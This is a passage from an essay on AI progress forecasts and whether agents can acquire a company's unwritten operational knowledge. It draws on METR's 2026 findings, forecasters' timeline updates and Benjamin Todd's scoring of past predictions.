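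People are also bad at estimating how much AI helps them, as METR's early-2025 trial of developers showed. METR (2026) tried to improve on surveys like Anthropic's by asking a larger group separately about speed (how much less time a task takes) and value (what a person, their team or its leaders would find worthwhile). The two can differ because people use AI for extra tasks that it does well but they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing.

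An engineer might use an agent to build ten charts that nobody needed and could truthfully report an enormous gain in speed, yet still have to decide alone which old system to switch off. A survey would be more useful for studying context if it asked staff about the last few times they had to correct an agent, and whether having a fact written down would have prevented the mistake.

Anthropic's later self-assessment may have been too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. The problems with the surveys therefore show that Anthropic needs better measurements, not that staff exaggerated what the models could do.

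### From AI research to other work

METR's result led some forecasters to shorten their timelines sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it implies AI is progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. That is five months ahead of AI 2027, a scenario several of them published in 2025. If nobody deliberately slows development, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which roughly means that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

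The next step, from automated AI research to AI that can do everyone else's work, is the one that matters for operational context. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's assessment provides no evidence about this step. People with longer timelines usually expect delays there, for instance because developers need data from fields outside AI research. This objection applies well to workplace knowledge, because an automated researcher can run thousands of experiments on model architecture in a data centre, but it can't learn the reasons behind an insurance company's odd rules that way.

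Patel could reply that an automated researcher has to invent a system that learns on the job, rather than collect that data itself. The system could then pick up the insurance company's rules as a new employee would. This is a good reply if learning ability is the main obstacle. But the system would still start out not knowing each company's rules, and could learn only from the conversations and records it was allowed to see.

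Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position between these. He thinks a twofold acceleration rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, in which extra research labour achieves little without more computing power for experiments, but not bottlenecks that appear later. The same is true of context. In the 40-hour project above, a team working twice as fast would still be well below its limit of 3.3 times, so it wouldn't yet have noticed how much the limit mattered.

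Forecasts still vary widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while the economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. They disagree less about the next few years than those dates suggest. Erdil puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%.

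A manager deciding whether to rely on veterans for the next two years has to take both probabilities seriously. However, these forecasts only cover what AI will be able to do, and a company could have a superhuman model in 2028 and still not let it listen to meetings. People would then have to tell it anything they had decided there.

### The record of past forecasts

Recent experience suggests that forecasts of AI progress are more likely to be too slow than too fast. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The general public and superforecasters (people with unusually strong forecasting records) did worst. AI experts came closer but also underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics,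 would reach 32% by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

Other forecasts fit this pattern. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI timelines, had expected AI progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

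As a base rate, this is a reason to prefer the shorter lags in the table above and to distrust anyone who is sure the advantage will last a decade. But it may not apply well to operational context. Developers can train models directly on millions of mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. For most of what a long-serving employee knows, there are few examples and no automatic check. Forecasters could therefore have been far too cautious about progress in mathematics and programming and still be about right, or even too optimistic, about progress in operational context.

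Todd cites revenue as well as test scores. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by his count they had reached $100 billion by July. In an earlier post, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculated that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Revenue is more relevant to workplaces than FrontierMath scores, because companies pay for agents they use. But it doesn't show whether agents are replacing insiders or being guided by them. If insiders who explain things well get the most out of agents, spending on agents could rise while those insiders become more valuable.

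The predictions closest to this question don't show the one-sided error that Todd found. Douglas's prediction seems to have been too early, Albanie was right about a jump in horizons but probably for the wrong reason, and Patel still holds his diagnosis but no longer holds his timeline. But three predictions are too few to give a base rate of their own.

Forecasters have also reacted to their mistakes. Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, now thinks people are updating too quickly. A forecaster who was too cautious in 2025 and in November 2026 moved the predicted date several years earlier may no longer be too cautious, so correcting again for past caution could overshoot.

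Forecasts about operational context would be easier to score if they named a test. A forecaster could predict when an agent will usually identify the current roadmap in Era by Eon, or when Epoch AI will accept a model's work on most of its 11 tasks. No agent identified the roadmap in 36 runs in September. Neither test would cover facts that were never recorded. A forecast about those would have to predict how often an agent asks the right person before acting, which a company could measure by comparing its agents' logs with what its longest-serving staff would have told them.
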